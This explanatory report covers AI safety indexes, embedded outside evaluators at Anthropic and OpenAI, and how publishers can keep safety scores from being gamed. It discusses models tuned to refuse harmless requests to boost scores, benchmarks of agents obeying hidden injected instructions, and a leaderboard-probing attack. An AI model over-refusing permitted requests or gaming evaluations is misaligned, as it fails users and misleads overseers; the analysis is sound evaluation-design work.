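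Companies also choose which safety assessments to take part in. Anthropic answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 but didn't submit a report for Stanford's 2025 index, while Meta took part in both. A company can also answer a survey but leave parts blank. In the responses published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company declined to describe its technical safety teams or say how many people worked on them, calling the matter confidential.

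Five companies also took part in the winter 2025 survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called their participation "a win for transparency".

Some companies have published fuller policies since their early grades. Meta, which received a failing grade in 2024, later published a safety framework that explains in more detail how it identifies risks. It rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have also published or updated frameworks. But they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so the law may have mattered more than the grades. xAI's grade fell from a D to an F even though it had updated its framework.

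The index hasn't stopped companies from weakening their safety pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all softened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the industry's voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

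Those four companies took the top four places. Rivals that all weaken the same promise can all keep their places in the ranking. Their grades could still fall, because the institute asks its experts to use absolute standards, but Anthropic kept its C+ and Meta's grade rose. The experts may have balanced the weaker pledges against improvements elsewhere. The companies might also have weakened their pledges further without the index.

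A company can object, sometimes fairly, that a score misses much of its safety work. For example, SaferAI's method gives little weight to research that a company hasn't turned into policy. But when a score is based on incomplete evidence, the company can often supply more.

Companies also choose which of their own test results to publish. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a web page of safety results for its models and promised to update it periodically. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) reports that OpenAI called the page only a "snapshot" and referred readers elsewhere for details. Publishing results after launch lets readers follow a model over time, but they can't tell from the page whether OpenAI left out results from other tests. Private testing on Arena creates the same problem, although a hidden safety result may involve a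 danger to users and not just a lower rank.

### Who controls what outside evaluators publish

Outside evaluators can check claims that a survey can't verify, but companies have often controlled what the evaluators could publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, could disclose only the non-public information that the participating companies approved. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account (METR, 2026).

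Anthropic had a veto over a review of part of its August 2026 risk report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a veto makes published reviews less informative, because readers may never hear about the ones a company blocked.

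Anthropic later gave up its power to veto what one group of evaluators publishes. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, which *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes as covering certain sensitive findings.

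Redactions can remove much of the important evidence from a report even when a company limits them to one kind of information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that the redactions had affected important evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

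A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling it a trade-off. The redacted evidence might help others build dangerous systems sooner, which is a safety argument for withholding it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't judge which reason matters more without seeing the evidence.

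OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September that independent evaluators would have employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four groups that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

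There can be a good reason to delay publishing an evaluator's findings. If the evaluator has found a way around a safeguard, publishing it immediately could help people misuse the model. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before publication. But during the delay, customers will keep using the model without knowing about the problem.

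The terms differ from group to group. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behavior. Transluce isn't taking payment. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of other non-public information, but Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down and give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

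Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms Apollo announced. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

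Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages.

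OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. But the company doesn't have to agree, and an employee with concerns may be less willing to talk if OpenAI has to know about the conversation first.

Admitting outside evaluators can also improve a company's grade. The Future of Life Institute considers independent review and outside testing before a model's release in its risk assessment domain. OpenAI led that domain in summer 2026 partly because it worked with outside testers. The institute now asks companies about their financial and other ties to each evaluator, which helps its experts judge how independent the testing was. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI began after the institute had finished collecting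 evidence for the summer 2026 edition, so they did not affect those grades.

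## How to publish safety scores that are harder to game

Companies will always want good safety scores, but the publisher can decide which ways of getting them will work. For example, on a test with 100 scenarios, Lab A might report results for all 100, of which its model passes 90, while Lab B reports only 60, of which its model passes 58. A chart showing the percentage of reported scenarios passed would put Lab B ahead, 97% to 90%.

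Readers can't tell from these figures which lab did better. The true rate for Lab B's model could be anywhere from 58%, if it would fail all 40 missing scenarios, to 98%, if it would pass them all. It beats Lab A's only if it would pass at least 33 of the 40, and a lab that chooses what to report is unlikely to have left out its best results.

### Who chooses the models and the tests

The publisher's most direct remedy is to announce a list of models and scenarios in advance and run every test itself. For example, it could test each large developer's most-used public model. If Lab B's model passed 30 of the 40 missing scenarios, Lab B's score would be 88%, two points behind Lab A's.

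The evidence that people avoid cases that could hurt their scores is strongest for angioplasty and weaker for AI companies, which may have other reasons for skipping a safety survey. But the rule is worth having even without gaming, because the first chart would mislead readers just as much if Lab B had skipped the 40 scenarios for innocent reasons.

The publisher has to pay for the tests, and it can test only models it has access to. It can't test company practices, such as how a company treats whistleblowers. For those, the best substitute is a fixed list of questions, with "not disclosed" printed wherever a company gave no answer.

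The tested model also has to be the one customers use. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines the system under test as a complete, fixed version of a chatbot. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) says that a company that advertises a result can't use different weights, standing instructions or safety filters from those in the test. Developers change these often, so a strict rule would make many scores expire quickly. A publisher could instead print the version and test date beside each score and mark it out of date after a major change.

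### What to do with missing results

Some results will be missing even when the publisher runs the tests, because a model crashes, gives unreadable output or lacks a feature. How the publisher handles these missing results can decide which model ranks first.

| Treatment of Lab B's 40 missing results | Lab B's score | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 97% | Lab B |
| Count them as passes | 98% | Lab B |
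| Count them as failures | 58% | Lab A |
| Show every possibility | 58% to 98% | Unknown |

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a real case much like Lab B. They ran InjecAgent, which tests whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave usable output on only 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack on 31.9% of those, so its rate over all 300 could be anywhere from 12.3% to 73.7%. Models that did worse on knowledge tests tended to have more unusable outputs, so the missing results weren't random.

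Counting missing results as failures gives companies no reason to hide a bad result, but it is unfair to a model that couldn't take part of the test. A reasonable compromise is to publish the range of possible scores and sort the table by the lower end, which puts Lab B at 58% until it supplies the missing results. The range is as wide as the share of missing results, so a lab that reports 95 of 100 scenarios has a range of only five points. If a lab has a good reason to omit a result, an outside committee can approve the exclusion, as Massachusetts arranged for its riskiest angioplasty patients.

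### Registering every entry

Suppose Lab B builds ten versions of its model, each of which would pass 88% of scenarios in the long run. On a 100-scenario test, the standard error is about 3 points. The best of the ten scores will average about 1.54 standard errors, or 4.6 points, too high, so Lab B can expect to publish about 93%. Its chance of beating Lab A's score of 90% rises from 23% with one version to 92% with ten.

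That assumes each version's luck is independent. If half the variance were shared because the versions answer the same scenarios, the gain would fall to about 3.3 points. The arithmetic is sound, and the private testing before Llama 4 shows that developers try many versions, but nobody has measured how much this inflates published safety scores.

A publisher can make safety scores harder to game by requiring developers to register each version before testing and by publishing every score, including those of versions later withdrawn. Readers who see one score of 93% and nine others around 88% can then tell that the highest may be partly luck. A limit of three versions, which Singh and colleagues suggested for Arena, would cut the expected gain from picking the highest score from 4.6 points to 2.5. The publisher can remove the rest by testing the chosen version again on new scenarios and ranking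 it only by the second score. Asking developers to rank their own versions before testing would also help.

Publishing every score also has a drawback, because scores reveal information about a hidden test. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows how someone could exploit this on a test with 1,000 examples and two possible answers to each. The attacker submits many sets of guesses, keeps those that score slightly above 50% and combines them by majority vote. Within 1,000 submissions, the attacker's score rises from 50% to 80%.

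The paper's remedy is to tell entrants their score only when it beats their previous best, which would conflict with publishing everything. Because the attack needs a great many entries, a publisher can instead limit each developer to a few and release all the scores together when the round ends.

Companies will still compare versions in private, using tests that the publisher never hears about and so can't register. These private comparisons do little harm if the official scenarios are new to the company. A version that did well on a practice test by luck is no more likely than any other to be lucky on different questions, so any advantage that remains is probably real. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* let companies use a practice test internally but forbid them to publish the results. A company that quotes an official grade must give the test's version and language and the date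 it looked up the result.

### Fixed dates and fresh questions

There is less evidence for distorted timing than for the other responses. Nobody has shown that AI developers delay safety results to get a better rank, and researchers have mostly failed to find a jump in surgical deaths after day 30. But fixed test dates are a simple precaution. A publisher could test whatever models are publicly available on two set dates each year.

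The main drawback of testing every six months is that a model released the day after a test could go ungraded until the next one, so major releases may need an extra test in between. A lab that knows the test date could also make its model unusually cautious for that week. To make this harder, the publisher can announce only the month, test through ordinary customer accounts and repeat a small sample of the test later.

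Keeping part of the test secret makes it harder to train for. AILuminate has 12,000 official prompts in English, which MLCommons keeps confidential. Another 12,000 are for practice, and a tenth of those are public. Ghosh and colleagues say there are also reserve prompts to rotate into the official set. MLCommons also hides the details of its automated judge, because a developer could otherwise use the judge as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe system.

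Keeping questions private will matter more for some tests than others. Training on Arena data greatly improved a Cohere model's results on a similar test, but Artificial Analysis found almost no gap between scores on the public and private questions in its factual benchmark. A developer that runs its own model can also record the private questions as they arrive during official testing, so the publisher needs to keep replacing them.

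Secret questions can contain mistakes that outsiders cannot correct. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) looked at five benchmarks with public results and found that removing tasks with major flaws changed scores enough to matter for rankings. A publisher can let outside auditors see the current questions, and it can publish questions as it retires them.

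New questions may also be harder than the ones they replace. If Lab A's unchanged model falls from 90% to 84%, and other unchanged models fall by about as much, the test has probably become harder. The publisher should therefore run some old models on each new test before anyone compares scores across rounds.

Changes to the scoring can cause the same confusion. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) audited a safety leaderboard for robot-control models and found a scoring defect that could make successful models look more dangerous. It recommends recording the exact version of the scoring program and keeping detailed logs, so that the publisher can re-score old results without repeating the tests. When an AI model judges the answers, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) recommends that publishers also disclose the judge's version, instructions and pass mark, and show whether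 other reasonable scoring methods give the same result. Those disclosures would make it easier to train a model to get high scores from the judge, which is why MLCommons keeps some of them secret. Publishers could instead give the details only to auditors.

### Why refusals need a score of their own

AILuminate counts only responses that break its rules, so a chatbot that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would get the top grade. The program prohibits developers from tuning a system to refuse the topics it tests, but it is hard to tell from refusals to harmful requests alone whether a developer was gaming the test or just being careful.

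Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, show the difference. Suppose the publisher adds 100 of them, and Lab B responds to its score of 88% by making its model refuse more.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 90% | 95% | 92.5% |
| Lab B, original | 88% | 95% | 91.5% |
| Lab B, more cautious | 98% | 70% | 84% |
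| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |

On harmful requests alone, Lab B moves from second place to a clear lead over Lab A, but the average also reflects how that gain made things worse for its users.

Real models show the same pattern. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.84 between models' safety scores and how often they refused harmless borderline requests. Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless requests. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a test of models that work with both text and images, GPT-5 had a higher rate of harmless results than Gemini 2.5, but most of those results were refusals.

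Models that refuse needlessly don't always get higher safety scores. Wang and colleagues found no association between needless refusals and scores on AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, though they compared only 17 models. But AgentHarm gives an agent credit for safety when it tries to do something harmful and fails. A publisher can avoid this by counting refusals, failed attempts and completed harm separately.

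Wang and colleagues also show that a poorly chosen formula can reward a model for not thinking at all. The R-Judge benchmark asks models whether records of AI agents' behavior are safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of them are unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches 100% and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives

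2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

Giving the same answer for every record scores higher than five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If the score is instead the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, the constant answer gets only 0.5.

An equal average isn't always right either, because a needless refusal usually wastes someone's time, while a harmful answer could help someone build a weapon. Lab B's extra caution prevents 10 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests but causes 25 more refusals per 100 harmless ones. If both kinds of request were equally common, the change would be worth making only if a harmful answer was at least 2.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. In ordinary use, harmless requests are far more common, so the threshold would be higher.

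*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) gives an example of a single score that penalizes both kinds of error. It seems better to print the two rates side by side and require a minimum on each for a top grade, since readers weigh them differently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* is set up this way, with one set of prompts that models should answer and another that they should refuse. The publisher should also mix both kinds of request in one session with one version of the model. Otherwise a lab could enter a cautious version for the harmful requests and a permissive one for the rest.

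This roughly doubles the size of the test, and someone has to decide what counts as a refusal. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes an answer that declined part of a request but offered safe alternatives. The scoring method labeled it a refusal, although the user might well have found it helpful.

### Ranks or tiers

Lab A's 90% and Lab B's original 88% are too close to support a ranking. Each lab was tested on only 100 scenarios, so Lab A's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, and Lab B's from about 80% to 93%. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, in *League tables and their limitations*, stressed that comparisons of schools and hospitals need to account for this kind of uncertainty.

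Ranks are useful because readers understand them and a lab in the middle of the table can gain from any improvement large enough to pass a rival. The publisher can keep ranks and show how uncertain they are. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that compares every pair of models and counts only the clear differences. If two of nine labs are clearly better than Lab A and four are clearly worse, Lab A's rank could be anywhere from third to fifth.

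Broad tiers go further by giving labs with similar scores the same grade. Xu and colleagues use their resampled rankings to give each model a range of plausible ranks. Starting at the top, they keep adding models to a tier as long as all the ranges in it share at least one rank. The top tier had more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks they studied.

The size of a tier depends on how cautious the publisher wants to be. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier grows from 13 systems to 29 if each range has to cover 99% of the resampled results instead of 80%. The publisher should choose this percentage before it sees the scores, because otherwise it could pick one that moves a favored company up a tier.

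Tiers create cutoffs, which give labs near them a strong reason to game the test. If a top grade requires 90%, a lab whose true rate is 88% has a one-in-three chance of reaching it with a single entry. If the lab can submit ten entries and count only the best, its chance rises to 98%, assuming the results are independent. A lab at 75% may see little point in working toward 80%.

The AILuminate safety benchmark makes most of its cutoffs harder to aim at by tying them to a reference based on the two best-scoring small open models. If 2% of the reference's answers break the rules, a system is graded "Very Good" at 1% or less and "Poor" at 6% or more. Only the top grade has a fixed limit, 0.1%. But a system's grade can fall because the reference improved. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that a system's margin of error can span several grades.

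On balance, tiers suit safety scores better than a lottery like ELF, provided the publisher prints each lab's score and its range beside its tier. Readers can then see that a lab just below a cutoff is hardly different from one just above it, which reduces the reward for crossing it. A lottery would remove the incentive to gamble for first place, but few people would trust a safety grade that depended partly on chance.

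### One total or separate measures

A total score can hide the result that matters most. If 20 of the 100 scenarios are about weapons and 80 are about less serious harms, a high total can include poor results on the weapons scenarios.

| | Less serious harms | Weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 78 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 90% |
| Lab B | 69 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 88% |

Lab A has the higher total, but Lab B is much better at the scenarios where a failure could kill people. If only the total counts, Lab A has no more reason to fix its weapons failures than its milder ones, and it will probably start with whichever are easiest to fix.

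Safety tests often rank the same models differently. Of 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm, scoring 0.89 out of 1, but the worst at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge, getting only 4% of them right. The two tests measure different things, so this doesn't mean that either is wrong. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly finds that Arena's rankings change a lot with the kind of request.

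Publishing a total still has advantages. Ghosh and colleagues want nontechnical readers to have one grade for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system. If the publisher doesn't provide a total, journalists and marketing departments will make their own. Separate measures are also noisier, because each uses fewer scenarios. With 20 weapons scenarios, Lab A's 60% has a standard error of 11 points. With more measures, each company is also more likely to find one on which it can claim to lead.

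How a publisher combines the measures affects how easily a developer can game the total. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) proposes counting how many separate tests a developer would have to train on to reach first place. Suppose two labs compete on five tests and one trails on all of them. If the total is an average, a huge gain on one test may be enough for the trailing lab to win. If the winner is the lab that does better on most tests, the trailing lab has to overtake its rival on three. But this second method counts a large safety lead on one test no more than a tiny one.

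Combining a total score with minimum standards keeps most of the benefits of each. The publisher could show every measure and give an overall grade no more than one tier above the lab's worst result on the severe risks. Lab A could no longer make up for its weapons failures with good results on milder harms. The minimums are cutoffs too, so the severe categories need more scenarios than the others to keep labs from passing or failing by luck.

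### Public names or private feedback first

Private feedback can lead to improvement without giving anyone a public ranking to protect. It is unclear from the hospital studies whether private feedback works as well as publication. Publication seems to add the most at hospitals near the bottom of the rankings.

Safety tests add a reason for some delay in publishing, because details of a newly found weakness could help people misuse the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends publishing overall results but giving detailed evidence only to the affected organizations and authorized reviewers. Showing a company its results before publication also lets it point out mistakes, such as a harmless answer that the judge marked as harmful.

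Giving a company private feedback before publication also has risks. The company could use the time to train on the failed scenarios, lobby for a better grade or try to block publication, while customers keep using the model without a warning.

The publisher can limit these problems by setting a fixed period, such as 30 days, and promising to publish the original score when it ends, whatever the company does. It would still correct factual errors openly. If the company fixes its model during that period, the publisher can test it on new scenarios and print both results. Lab B might then appear as "88% in March, 94% in April", which gives it credit for the repair without hiding the first result.

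### Signs of gaming

Even with good rules, companies may find new ways around them. Each of the following signs also has innocent explanations.

| What to watch | Possible sign of gaming | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A lab stops reporting scenarios it used to fail | The new model lacks a feature |
| Refusals of harmless requests | They jump before the test and fall afterwards | The lab was fixing a real danger |
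| Public and held-back scores | One lab does much worse on held-back questions | The lab is weak on the topics they cover |
| Scores near a cutoff | Many fall just above it and few just below | Labs worked honestly toward the standard |
| Later incidents | A highly graded model causes many | More people use it, or report its failures |

Comparing labs helps to explain why a lab scores lower on the held-back questions than on the public ones. If every lab scores five points lower, the held-back questions are probably harder. If only Lab B does, the publisher should check whether Lab B trained on the public questions.

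Bunching is easy to see in a large group. Suppose 14 scores fall within two points of a cutoff, and 12 of them are on the upper side. If both sides were equally likely, 12 or more would land on the upper side less than 1% of the time. But few companies train leading models, so the publisher would have to combine results from many models or several years.

Reported incidents, where there are any, are the most important check because the publisher can use them to test whether the scores predict anything. They are also the hardest to interpret, because companies rarely disclose how much people use each model. A model with 20 reported incidents in a billion conversations has a lower rate than one with 5 in 10 million. The publisher could require usage figures for a top grade.

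These signs should lead to an investigation, not an automatic penalty. Under AILuminate's rules, even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. That may deter cheating, but it could also discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes.

### Where surgeons and analysts are poor guides

In some ways AI models are easier to compare than surgeons. Surgeons operate on different patients, so New York has to estimate how hard each surgeon's cases were. A publisher can give every model the same scenarios and repeat each one many times, which removes most of the need for risk adjustment.

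Unlike a surgeon's score, which comes from real operations, a model's score comes from tests that only imitate real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) advises designers to state that passing doesn't guarantee safety against untested risks. It adds that a model's score doesn't apply to the whole system around it, which may have its own safeguards or weaknesses. A developer, unlike a surgeon, can also test many versions and report only the best score, or quickly replace the scored model with an untested one.

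Refusals are also harder to interpret for models than for surgeons. A surgeon who turns away a treatable patient to protect a score may harm that patient, so the surgical studies could count it as a warning sign when surgeons treated fewer sick patients. But a model is right to turn away someone who wants to make a weapon, so more refusals could be good or bad, depending on which requests it refuses.

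Publishing more detail about a model's failures could also help some users who are looking for ways around its safeguards. Hospital reports don't carry this danger because patients don't look for ways to make an operation fail.

There are also thousands of analysts, enough for economists to compare those who narrowly won a title with those who narrowly missed it. An index of about nine companies is too small for anyone to do that reliably. Small groups can also produce misleading results. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared once they had 18 models. A publisher may therefore have to choose its rules before anyone can measure how well they work on AI companies.
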